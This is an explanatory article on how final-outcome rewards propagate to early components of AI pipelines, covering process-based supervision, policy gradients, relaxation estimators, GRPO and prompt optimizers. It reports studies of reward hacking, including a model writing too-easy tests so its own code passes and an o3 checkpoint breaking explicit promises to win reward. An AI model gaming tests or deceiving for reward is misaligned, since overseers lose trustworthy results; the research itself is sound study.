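# How Outcome Reward Reaches the Early Components of AI Pipelines

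## Pipelines, outcome reward and components with short horizons

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which the output of one component becomes input to another. A component, or module, is one model call or one trained network with its own assigned job. For example, one component may write a search query and another may read the results. Developers often tune the whole system on a single score for its finished output, but the output of early components passes through other models before anything is scored. Tuning on the final score might make an early component better at its assigned job, or it might make the component do whatever raises the score, regardless of that job. The result depends partly on how the score gets back to the component, and developers have three main ways of sending it there.

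### A pipeline that splits questions

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, built a pipeline with two components. The Decomposer takes a question that needs several steps of reasoning, along with some supporting passages, and writes a short list of simpler questions. The Solver answers those in order and returns the final answer. For example, given the question "What is the population of the country that contains Mount Everest?", the Decomposer should first ask which country that is, and then write "What is the population of #1?", where #1 stands for the Solver's answer to the first sub-question. The Decomposer's instructions forbid it from writing "What is the population of Nepal?", because identifying the country is the Solver's job.

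The forbidden version also gets the right answer, but the rule keeps the work divided. Designers divide work so that a large model can plan while cheaper ones execute, several solvers can work at once, and a person can check the steps. In this pipeline the Decomposer has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the Solver has half a billion. If the Decomposer looks up Nepal by itself, the work is no longer divided between them.

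The Decomposer is upstream and the Solver is downstream, which means only that the Decomposer runs first. The interface is what passes between them. Here it is discrete text, but in other pipelines it is a set of continuous numbers, and some tuning methods work only with those. The outcome reward is one score for the pipeline's final output, in this case for whether the final answer is correct. A local standard measures how well a component does its own job, regardless of what happens later. For the Decomposer, it would cover whether the sub-questions are simple, chain together, and leave out names that the Decomposer took from the passages. A grader could apply that standard without running the Solver.

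That check is useful because some scores look local but aren't. *LM²* (2024) describes another question-splitting system, which rewards its decomposer at every sub-question based on a separate verifier model's verdict. That verdict is about the solver's answer, such as whether the solver miscalculated or misread the sub-question, so the decomposer's step-by-step rewards still depend on what the solver does downstream.

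A myopic component is more likely to produce outputs that suit its immediate task, whatever their later consequences. A myopic Decomposer writes "#1" because that is what a good decomposition looks like, and would do so even if the Solver were bound to fail. A Decomposer with a longer horizon writes whatever gets the Solver to the right answer. The two would write the same thing on many questions, so it is hard to tell from the outputs which one a developer has.

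### Judging the step or judging the result

The best-known argument for supervising each component on its own step is an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun, published on 6 April 2022 by Ought, the organisation then building the research assistant Elicit. Ought placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. In an outcome-based system, developers optimize the system end to end and supervise the final result. For question answering, a developer could train one network to map questions to answers, or train separate networks to write search queries, extract relevant text and summarize, each on human examples or feedback for its own step. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web, was between the two because it learned whatever query strategies led to highly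 rated final answers.

Ought preferred process for two reasons. First, some tasks offer no outcome to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to grade a forecast, but people can check the reasoning behind it, much as engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Second, outcome measures are proxies that do not fully separate good results from results that only seem good, and a capable enough system optimized on such a measure will end up exploiting the difference. The system has less opportunity to do this if every component is included because it fills a role that people understand.

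The essay reported no experiment. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues later tested a very similar method in *MONA* (2025). *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay updated in 2025, treats that method and Ought's as the same idea. In one of the *MONA* experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which was rewarded based on those same tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) credits the test-writing step with what the code earns later. It produced tests that were correct but too easy, and code that passed them but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. When the researchers let each step learn only from its own reward, the measured score went down and the code got better. The experiment used a two-step toy problem and a model that the researchers had told to be a bad programmer so that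 it had room to improve. It shows that the mechanism is real but provides little evidence of how often it causes problems.

The grade for the early step also has to not depend on the later result. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step by having a frozen model carry out the second, and the gaming returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes how the method approaches ordinary reinforcement learning as the overseer's approval depends more on achieved outcomes.

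Not everyone trains this way, mostly because it lowers performance. Farquhar and colleagues expected their method to miss good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen, and they advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. Ought also acknowledged that on any one metric, "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", though the components would then no longer mean anything in isolation.

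*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that training on step rewards preserves the best final outcome only if the actions that collect the most step reward over the whole run also lead to the best outcome. If step reward and outcome reward rank actions in opposite orders, a component that meets its local standard perfectly is the wrong component for the result. This happens in the Everest pipeline. The local standard ranks "#1" above "Nepal", but the small Solver often cannot handle the abstract version, so the outcome reward reverses that ranking. Cao and colleagues saw their Decomposer move toward the reversed ranking during training.

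Ought hoped that process-based systems could resist this pressure. A system might include an evaluator that rejected any change that made a component's role less clear, even if the change improved results. In a 2022 comment on the essay, Ivan Vendrov asked why the people maintaining a system would add such a rule when they "would face strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric". Vendrov thought modular systems could still win on cost. A robot arm built from a generic vision network and a generic action network is likely to be cheaper than one trained from scratch, because many products share the cost of training.

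Vendrov also doubted the safety argument, suggesting that a system optimized for a known outcome in a known environment may be easier to predict than thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, scarce human supervision might do more good in specifying the outcome better. Another commenter on the Ought essay countered that maintainers have their own reason to care about process, because a system tuned only on the outcome may misbehave on inputs unlike its training data.

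Vendrov's narrow forecast looks right so far, at least in research on language-model pipelines. Cao and colleagues list six methods from 2024 to 2026 that tune pipelines against a final metric, and none has a term for whether a module keeps to its role. This is evidence of pressure to improve the final metric, but it doesn't show whether Vendrov was also right about safety.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

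When developers report that an early component "learned from the final result", they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

1. Reach: the outcome reward changes the component. Its weights or its prompt come out different because of the final score.
2. Shaping: the change moves the component's behaviour toward outputs that raise downstream success.
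3. Representation: the component itself has some internal stand-in for downstream success, and chooses outputs to bring that success about.

Reach is the easiest to establish. The test is to apply the tuning step twice to the same batch of runs, from the same starting point, changing only the final scores. If the Decomposer's weights or prompt differ between the two results, the score reaches it. Reach alone does not guarantee improvement, because a score so noisy that it pushes the Decomposer in random directions would also pass this test.

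Establishing shaping requires a comparison of behaviour. One test is to run the tuned Decomposer in front of the original Solver and count the correct final answers. A rise would be some evidence, but a Decomposer that had only got better at its assigned job would produce one too. The evidence would be stronger if final accuracy rose while the sub-questions got worse as decompositions. It would also be stronger if two copies of the Decomposer, tuned in front of different Solvers, learned different behaviour. If one learns to write "Nepal" for a weak Solver and the other keeps "#1" for a strong one, the difference must come from downstream.

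None of that shows representation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In its thermostat example, if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before. Its designers would probably have built a different one had they known, so the adaptation belongs to the thermostat together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning. The training process would arrive at a different policy in a changed environment, but the finished policy, with its weights frozen, generally would not change. A Decomposer could therefore write "Nepal" because training found that this helps the Solver, and go on writing it for a new Solver that needs no help. Such a component may still be myopic,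 even though its behaviour has a downstream cause.

Training that ignores later rewards does not guarantee a myopic component. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models, which learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time but still produce coherent paragraphs.

Evidence for representation has to come from the tuned component. One approach is to change its beliefs about the consequences of its output, without giving it any new reward, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with single models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders reward finishing the task, even dishonestly, while the other copy's documents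 implied that graders reward honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. At a late checkpoint, the copy trained on the documents about rewarding completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, explains why the contrast between copies matters. A model that has read a great deal about some behaviour may produce more of it merely because of that exposure, or because it infers that users also want it. The equivalent for the Everest pipeline would be two copies of the tuned Decomposer, one taught that the Solver handles references like "#1" reliably and the other that it fails on them. If the first then wrote "#1" and the second "Nepal", it would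 be hard to attribute the difference to habit.

The other approach is to examine a model's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model moved through small grids toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time, which looks like a step taken for a later result. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Because behaviour alone was ambiguous, the researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's upcoming moves. A probe that could read the Solver's likely success from the Decomposer's activity would be comparable evidence, though not conclusive, since a model can carry information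 that it never uses. A further test would be to alter that information and see whether the sub-questions change.

The distinction matters in practice because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) argues, systems that behave identically in training can behave very differently in deployment, depending on what drove the behaviour.

### Three routes back to an early component

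Backpropagation works backwards through the pipeline to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the final loss (a measure of error). It requires an interface that carries continuous numbers, so it can't pass through ordinary text like the Decomposer's sub-questions. Policy gradients work even when the interface is text. The pipeline tries many outputs, and training makes the ones that preceded an above-average score more likely. Cao and colleagues trained their Decomposer this way. Prompt optimization leaves the models' weights unchanged and rewrites the instructions or examples that the models receive, guided by scores and often by written criticism of what went wrong. With this method, the Nepal shortcut could appear as a plain English sentence in the Decomposer's prompt, where anyone could read it.

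## Mathematical analysis of backpropagation and policy gradients across an interface

An upstream module with parameters θ receives an input x and sends a message m to a downstream module, which produces the final output. A scorer then gives that output a reward R. Backpropagation and policy gradients are two ways to estimate how much the average reward would change if θ changed slightly. The estimate is a gradient, with one entry per parameter, and each training step moves θ a small distance along it.

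### A continuous message and a sampled one

Suppose that the message is a list of numbers, m = f(x; θ), and that R varies smoothly with it. The chain rule then gives the gradient for one run:

dR/dθ = (∂R/∂m) · (∂m/∂θ)

Backpropagating through the downstream module gives ∂R/∂m, which holds the rate at which R changes with each number in the message. A single run with a message of 1,000 numbers therefore gives 1,000 separate derivatives. Multiplying by ∂m/∂θ converts them into a gradient for the upstream weights. The developer needs access to the downstream module's internals to compute ∂R/∂m, but doesn't have to train that module, because gradients can pass through frozen weights.

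Text has no such slope, because there is no slightly larger version of the word "Nepal". The probability p(m | x) of each message does vary smoothly with θ, though, so the derivation for text starts there. Write r(m) for the average reward after message m. The pipeline's average reward is

J(θ) = Σ p(m | x) r(m)

where the sum runs over all possible messages. If the downstream module has its own weights, θ affects only the probabilities, and so ∇J = Σ ∇p(m | x) r(m). Nobody can evaluate that sum for real text, because there are too many possible messages. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns it into an average over the messages that the module actually sends:

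∇J = E[R ∇log p(m | x)]

In practice, the developer runs the pipeline, records R, and multiplies it by ∇log p, the direction in which to move θ to make the message from that run more likely. Statisticians call ∇log p the score function, but it is unrelated to the score on the pipeline's output.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to a family of learning rules of this form. Williams considered a network of units that have random outputs and all receive the same reward. Each weight changes by a learning rate times (R − b) times its own ∂log p, where b is a baseline. Williams proved that, if all weights have the same learning rate, the average change equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward. The rule uses only the correlation between each unit's output and the reward, so it needs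 no information about which units feed into which others.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives a general rule for estimating gradients through any mixture of calculated and sampled steps. Derivatives pass back through calculated steps but stop at a sampled one. There the estimator adds the gradient of the sample's log-probability times the sum of all costs downstream of it. Those costs are fixed numbers observed in the run, so this term needs no derivative of anything after the sample. A developer can therefore train a module that sends its output to a search engine, or to a model behind a commercial interface, even though backpropagation can't pass through either.

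Backpropagation can pass through some random steps, but it can't pass through text because text is discrete. Williams pointed out that a draw from a normal distribution can be written as y = μ + σz, where z is noise that doesn't depend on the weights, and derivatives then pass through μ and σ as usual.

When both estimators apply, Schulman and colleagues usually prefer differentiating through the message because the score-function estimate tends to be noisier. Its variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled quantities, and a text message contains one per token. Differentiating through the message is also noisy if small changes to the numbers in the message change the reward abruptly.

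### A pipeline with two possible messages

In this example with invented numbers, the Decomposer from the Everest pipeline chooses between two messages. Message A names Nepal, and message B uses the reference "#1". The module sends A with probability sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ is 0, so it sends each message half the time. The pipeline succeeds 80% of the time after A and 40% after B. Under the local standard, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.9, which reverses the ranking.

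Average success is 0.4 + 0.4 sigmoid(θ). The slope of the sigmoid at 0 is 0.25, so the true gradient is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, towards A. Training on the local standard instead would give a gradient of (0.3 − 0.9) × 0.25 = −0.15, towards B. The outcome gradient doesn't include the local standard, so B's higher score on that standard has no effect unless the developer adds a term for it. If the reward were the outcome plus λ times the local standard, the gradient would be 0.1 − 0.15λ, and training would push towards B once λ exceeded two-thirds.

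The gradient also depends on the downstream module. If a stronger Solver succeeded 80% of the time after either message, the gradient would be zero, so the outcome reward would not favor either message.

The policy-gradient estimate from a single run is much noisier than these averages. Here ∂log p/∂θ is 0.5 after A and −0.5 after B, and R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimate is 0.5 in the 40% of runs where A succeeds, −0.5 in the 20% where B succeeds, and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.1, which equals the true gradient, but its variance is 0.14, giving a standard deviation of about 0.37, nearly four times the gradient. Whenever B succeeds, the update makes B more likely, and only averaging over many runs corrects this.

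Subtracting a baseline b from R helps. It leaves the average alone because ∇log p averages to zero, which follows from the probabilities always adding up to 1. The one condition is that b must not depend on the message drawn. With b = 0.6, the overall success rate, the four cases are:

| Run | Share of runs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 40% | +0.2 |
| A fails | 10% | −0.3 |
| B succeeds | 20% | −0.2 |
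| B fails | 30% | +0.3 |

The average is still 0.1, but the variance falls to 0.05, and 70% of runs now push towards A instead of 40%. Schulman and colleagues give a formula for the baseline that minimizes variance, an average of the reward weighted by the squared score function. Both messages have the same squared score here, so the best baseline is the plain average reward, 0.6. Reducing the standard error to half the gradient would take 56 runs without the baseline and 20 with it.

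All of the remaining variance comes from the Solver, because after both A and B the estimate's mean over the Solver's randomness is exactly 0.1. Averaging n independent Solver runs per message would therefore divide the variance by n, without any new messages from the Decomposer.

Training can settle on B even when the average update favors A. Williams discussed a two-action version of REINFORCE without a baseline that always settles on one action and has some chance of settling on the worse one. In this example, a run of lucky successes after B could make A so rare that the module hardly ever tries it again.

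### Replacing the choice with something continuous

Backpropagation can handle the choice between A and B if the developer makes that choice continuous. For example, the module can send a number z = sigmoid(θ) between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for A and 0 for B. In a language model, the equivalent is a blend of the vectors that represent two words. The downstream module may never have received such blends before, so its behaviour between the endpoints could be almost anything.

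Suppose that success is 0.4 + 0.4z³. This agrees with the original pipeline at both endpoints. Its gradient at θ = 0 is 1.2z² × 0.25 = 0.075, while the true gradient is 0.1. The difference is relaxation bias. Averaging over more runs wouldn't remove it, because backpropagation computes the correct gradient of a slightly different pipeline.

The size of the error changes during training. When the module sends A only 10% of the time, the relaxed gradient is 3% of the true one, and learning nearly stalls. At 90%, it is more than twice the true one. The relaxed gradient still always points towards A, because the curve always rises. A different curve, 0.4 + 0.4z + 1.2z(1 − z)(1 − 2z), has the same endpoints but falls in the middle, and its gradient at θ = 0 is −0.05, towards B. Testing the pipeline on A and B alone would not reveal this problem, because the two curves differ only between the endpoints.

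A straight-through estimator sends the downstream module a real A or B rather than a blend, but in the backward pass it treats the message as if it had been the smooth probability. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes the estimator as biased but less noisy than REINFORCE. With the cubic curve, the slope is 1.2 at A and 0 at B, so the gradient estimate is 0.3 when A is sent and 0 when B is sent. The average, 0.15, is 50% larger than the true gradient.

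Wang and Bui also explain where this bias comes from. The straight-through method estimates the reward of the unsent message by extending a straight line from the reward of the sent one. The true difference in success between A and B is 0.4, but the line from A gives 1.2 and the line from B gives 0, for an average of 0.6. A newer estimator, ReinMax, averages the slopes at A and B, which would be exact if the reward curve were quadratic. With the cubic curve, it gives 0.15 at θ = 0, the same as straight-through. ReinMax is also noisier. In a small network with discrete internal codes, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through.

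The Gumbel-softmax method, introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), replaces a module's random choice of a single option with a random blend of the options. It adds random noise to the module's preference for each option, then converts the results into the blend's weights. As a temperature setting is lowered towards zero, the blend approaches a single option, and the gradient estimate becomes less biased but has higher variance. A straight-through version sends a single option forward and uses the blend only for the backward pass.

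Here is how the methods compare on the cubic curve at θ = 0:

| Method | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.100 | none |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| Policy gradient, baseline 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Fixed blend | 0.075 | 0 |
| Straight-through | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.075 |

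The comparison favors the relaxed methods because it assumes that backpropagation gets the exact slope of the success probability, while each policy-gradient run gets only a pass or a fail. Every method in the table still moves the module towards A, the message that scores lower on the local standard.

Programmers implement several of these methods with a stop-gradient, an instruction that leaves a value unchanged on the forward pass and treats it as a constant on the backward pass. For a straight-through message, they send soft + stop-gradient(hard − soft), which equals the hard choice but has the derivative of the soft one. Policy-gradient code can multiply log p by a stop-gradient of (R − b) and run ordinary backpropagation on the product.

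A stop-gradient on the message m blocks all backpropagation from the downstream module to the upstream parameters θ, because it sets ∂m/∂θ to zero. It doesn't affect a policy gradient, which doesn't pass through the downstream module. The outcome can therefore still change the upstream module even if "no gradients flow between modules".

### How the signal changes over many stages

In a longer pipeline, backpropagation multiplies one slope per stage. *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for DiffMAS, a system whose agents pass each other a transformer's stored internal numbers instead of text. Proposition 3.1 of the paper compares two kinds of interface in a pipeline of K stages with final loss L.

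In an overwriting interface, each stage replaces a fixed-size list of numbers h with a new one. Suppose that no stage can pass on a small change at more than ρ times its original size, where ρ is below 1. Then the gradient at stage j satisfies

‖∂L/∂h_j‖ ≤ ρ^(K−j) ‖∂L/∂h_K‖

where the double bars measure the overall size of a list of numbers. With ρ = 0.5 and four stages, the gradient at the first stage is at most an eighth of the gradient at the last.

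In a concatenating interface, each stage adds its own block of numbers Z_j to a growing record Z and leaves the earlier blocks alone. The proposition then gives

‖∂L/∂Z_j‖ ≤ ‖∂L/∂Z‖

with no factor that shrinks with depth. The proof is short, because part of a list can't be larger than the whole list.

The proposition doesn't establish Yu and colleagues' inference that all intermediate agents "contribute comparably accessible gradient signal", whatever their position. Both results are upper bounds, which hold even when a gradient is zero. For example, the first agent's gradient is zero if the last agent ignores the first agent's block.

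The comparison also assumes that the stages of overwriting systems do not amplify small changes. If they do, gradients can grow with depth instead of shrinking. The appendix states that it does not claim real systems meet this assumption. The second bound also covers only the direct effect of each block on the loss. In DiffMAS, later agents compute their blocks from earlier ones, so part of an early agent's influence still passes through a chain of stages, where slopes multiply as before. Showing that the early stages get a strong signal would require a lower bound on the gradient at each stage, or measurements of it.

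### A baseline from a group of runs

For language models, a common way to get a baseline is to run the same question several times. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this as GRPO, which uses the average reward over a group of sampled outputs in place of a separate network trained to predict reward. For run i in a group of G, the advantage is

Â_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. GRPO then maximizes the following, averaged over the runs in the group:

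(1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min[ω_t Â_i, clip(ω_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_i] − β KL }

Here |o_i| is the length of output i in tokens, and ω_t is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the model generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio beyond a small range around 1. The KL term penalizes drift from a reference model. At the start of an update every ω_t is 1, so the gradient is the policy gradient given earlier with Â_i in place of R, apart from the length division and the KL penalty.

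Suppose that the two-message pipeline runs four times, succeeding twice after A, then failing once after B and once after A. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training on the first two runs makes A more likely, training on the third makes B less likely, and training on the fourth makes A less likely. The net effect is to make A more likely.

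The formula departs from a plain policy gradient in several ways:

- The mean includes the run's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the message drawn. This turns out to be harmless. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) shows that multiplying by G/(G − 1) recovers the baseline computed from the other runs alone, so only the step size changes.
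- Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the direction for a single question, if the group is large. *SocialRL* (2026) finds that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/G. Across many questions, however, the division changes their relative weight. A question that the pipeline gets right 99% of the time counts about five times as much as one that it gets right half the time. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), large groups with pass/fail rewards follow the slope of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate, instead of the slope of p.
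- A group with identical rewards teaches nothing. With four runs and a 60% success rate, that happens about 16% of the time. Looking only at the other groups distorts the baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that their mean overestimates success on hard questions and underestimates it on easy ones. In this example it would average about 0.56 instead of 0.6.
- Dividing by output length makes the penalty per token smaller for long failures than for short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removed this division, along with the one by the standard deviation, and incorrect answers became substantially shorter.

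In a pipeline, the developer must also decide which outputs to compare. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, group calls to the same module across runs and give each call the reward of the whole run. The first module's calls in a group all have the same input, so the group mean is a natural baseline. Later modules receive different messages in different runs, so their group mean mixes easy inputs with hard ones. For example, the Solver's baseline would be 0.6 whether it received A or B, even though its chance of success was 80% with A and 40% with B. Using the same baseline for both adds noise to the Solver's updates but doesn't bias them.

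Within each call, every token gets the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter runs. Agents may take 10 to 100 or more turns, and a wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

### One reward for everyone, or only for the winner

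Because a shared reward is noisy, it may be better to give each module a more selective one. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) compares these options mathematically. Ben-Gal and Tong found that giving every agent the system's reward follows the right gradient on average, but with noise from the other agents' randomness. Their definitions cover agents in sequence as well as in parallel, and their formula for this noise applies directly to the Decomposer.

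The formula splits the variance of an estimate of the form reward minus baseline into three parts. The first is variance that no baseline can remove, the second comes from using a baseline other than the best one, and the third comes from whatever happens after the module acts. In the two-message example, these are 0, 0.09 and 0.05, which add up to the 0.14 found earlier. The baseline of 0.6 removes the 0.09.

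Ben-Gal and Tong also proved that the distribution of rewards alone isn't enough to identify which components contributed. A 60% success rate could come from a pipeline that succeeds 80% of the time after A and 40% after B, or from one that succeeds 60% of the time after either. The Decomposer's choice of message affects the success rate only in the first pipeline. Telling the two apart requires records that pair each reward with the message that preceded it.

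Their main result about selective reward concerns a different arrangement, in which several agents answer the same question in parallel, without seeing each other's work, and a router picks one answer. Under a winner-take-all rule, only the chosen agent gets the reward. This rule is biased because an agent can gain by taking selections away from others that would have answered just as well.

In one example, the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8, and both agents have the correct answer. Removing agent 1 would not reduce the system's reward, but winner-take-all gives it an average reward of 0.8. The bias equals the reward that an agent takes from its competitors, and it disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers.

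The better alternative is to subtract a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output, such as an estimate of what the system would have earned without that agent. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, so it can only help by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong tested this by training 3-billion-parameter language models on school mathematics problems. No method was clearly best with three agents, but with nine, a signal of this kind beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of 10 agents trained on shared reward collapsed, while none trained on this signal did.

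Those experiments provide less evidence about winner-take-all, because the router in the nine-agent test chose at random, which removes the bias. Winner-take-all did about as well as the new signal in that test. The evidence that the bias does harm comes from the proof and from eight tiny systems with exact gradients, where winner-take-all finished below shared reward every time.

None of these experiments involved a sequence of modules, and winner-take-all has no direct counterpart in one, since a Decomposer and a Solver don't compete for selection. A shared reward is still unbiased for every module in the chain. A less noisy signal might help there too, but a baseline based on removing an agent often makes no sense in a sequence. For example, a Solver without a Decomposer has no sub-questions to answer. For these cases, Ben-Gal and Tong define a baseline that keeps the module in place and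 averages over what it might have sent.

### When two modules share weights

Both derivations assumed that θ belonged to the upstream module alone. Many pipelines instead use one language model for every module, with a different prompt for each. If y is the downstream module's output, the gradient then has two terms:

∇J = E[R ∇log p(m | x)] + E[R ∇log p(y | m)]

The left-hand term credits the message, and the right-hand term credits the downstream output. Both change the same θ. If a developer deleted the left-hand term, the upstream module would get no credit, but its behaviour would still change. For a small step, the log-probability of a message would change by roughly the step size times the inner product of that message's ∇log p and the downstream gradient. This inner product may be positive, negative or close to zero, and nothing in the calculation makes it larger for messages that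 help.

The two-message example can show this going wrong. Suppose the Solver uses the same θ to decide whether to answer briefly, which it does with probability sigmoid(−θ), and brief answers succeed 20 percentage points more often than long ones after either message, with the averages still 80% and 40%. The downstream term is then −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05, and the upstream term is still 0.1. Their sum is 0.05, which pushes the Decomposer towards A. If the developer rewards only the Solver, θ falls and the Solver learns to answer briefly. As a side effect, the Decomposer sends B more often, which makes it worse for the pipeline.

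The outcome reward reaches the Decomposer here but doesn't shape it toward downstream success. A change in an upstream module is therefore weak evidence that training credited the module's messages.

The mathematics of weight sharing goes back to Williams, who considered a network that runs for several time steps before it receives a single reward. Each weight is used at every step, so its update is the sum of its ∂log p over all the steps, multiplied by (R − b). The update for a model that serves as both Decomposer and Solver is much the same, except that the sum is over modules instead of time steps.

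Components often share weights in practice. In the experiments by Ziems and colleagues, all trainable modules used one adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model), so a reward for any call changed every module. DiffMAS also runs its agents on one transformer, but the paper describes the training in two conflicting ways. In the main text, gradients pass back through every agent's contribution. In a diagram, the earlier agents build their part of the record without gradient updates, and training changes only the final agent's adapter. If the diagram is correct, the final loss could affect earlier agents only if they used that adapter too.

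Separate adapters would remove the ambiguity, because any change in the upstream module would have to come from credit for its own messages. The Everest pipeline already avoids this ambiguity because its Decomposer and Solver are networks of different sizes.

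## Analysis of how prompt optimizers carry an outcome back to an early module

Prompt optimizers change only the text of a module's prompt, so they compute neither ∂R/∂m nor ∇log p. The final result can influence that text in two ways. A language model can read what happened during a run and write a diagnosis of what went wrong and what to change. An acceptance test can run the whole pipeline with the new text and keep it only if the score is good enough. An optimizer can have one without the other, and only the acceptance test depends on what the new prompt does.

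The two-message pipeline succeeds 80% of the time after the Decomposer sends A ("Nepal") and 40% of the time after it sends B ("#1"). The Decomposer currently sends A 50% of the time, and a prompt optimizer would have to find words that make it send A more often.

### Examples from runs that worked

The simplest procedure involves no diagnosis. DSPy is a framework for building pipelines out of declared modules, and Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, gave it an optimizer that works by bootstrapping:

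1. It runs the pipeline on training questions and records every module's input and output.
2. It scores the final outputs and throws away the runs that fail.
3. It takes each module's input and output from the remaining runs as worked examples for that module's prompt.

A longer version assembles many sets of examples, scores the whole pipeline with each, and keeps the highest-scoring set. The developer needs at most labels for the final answers, and none for the steps in between.

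An upstream module's new examples are therefore outputs that happened to come before a success. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) write in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* that after a high-scoring run, "we assume the trace to be correct". By the local standard, that assumption often fails in the Everest pipeline. A precedes success in 40% of runs and B in 20%, so two-thirds of the Decomposer's examples would show it naming Nepal.

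If the Decomposer sent each message as often as it appears in its examples, it would then send A 67% of the time. Each round changes A's share from p to 2p/(1 + p), so further rounds would raise it to 80% and then 89%. Khattab and colleagues ran the procedure twice in some experiments, using the optimized program to produce examples for the next round. With the stronger Solver, which succeeds 80% of the time after either message, the filter would keep A and B at the same rate and the share wouldn't change. The Solver's success rates after each message therefore determine the direction of the change, as they do with a policy gradient.

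Small sets of examples are noisy. A set of three would contain more Bs than As about 26% of the time, even though A works better. Scoring the whole pipeline with each set helps filter out these misleading sets, because the score measures how the examples affect the final result.

The filter also keeps anything that the metric doesn't penalize. In one experiment, Khattab and colleagues had a single module answer school mathematics problems directly, without a separate field for reasoning. After bootstrapping, its examples showed it reasoning inside the answer field, because the metric checked only the last number there. GPT-3.5's accuracy on development questions rose from 24% to 65% after two rounds. This program had no downstream module, but in a pipeline, the content of a field passed between modules could change in the same way if the final metric didn't penalize the change.

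### Testing combinations of prompts

Bootstrapping collects examples but doesn't write instructions. MIPRO, the optimizer that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues developed as a successor, does both. It first bootstraps several sets of examples for each module. A language model called the proposer then writes several instructions for each module. Finally, MIPRO searches for the best combination of instructions and example sets, choosing one of each for every module.

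When the proposer writes an instruction for the Decomposer, it receives a summary of the dataset, the pipeline's code, a description of what the pipeline does, some worked examples and a basic instruction to improve on. It may also receive earlier instructions with their scores, and a tip such as "Don't be afraid to be creative!" The code shows that a Solver comes next, but the proposer receives no account of any particular failure, so it has no information that the Solver has trouble with "#1".

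MIPRO assigns credit using a separate statistical model, which predicts the pipeline's score from the choices made for every module. In each trial, MIPRO uses that model to pick a promising combination of choices, runs the pipeline on a small random batch of questions, and updates the model with the score. It periodically scores the leading combinations on the full training set and finally returns the best of those.

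Suppose one candidate instruction makes the Decomposer send A 90% of the time and another leaves the rate at 50%. If the Solver's prompts make no difference, trials with the first instruction average 76% success and trials with the second average 60%. The model can learn to prefer the first instruction without any explanation of why it works.

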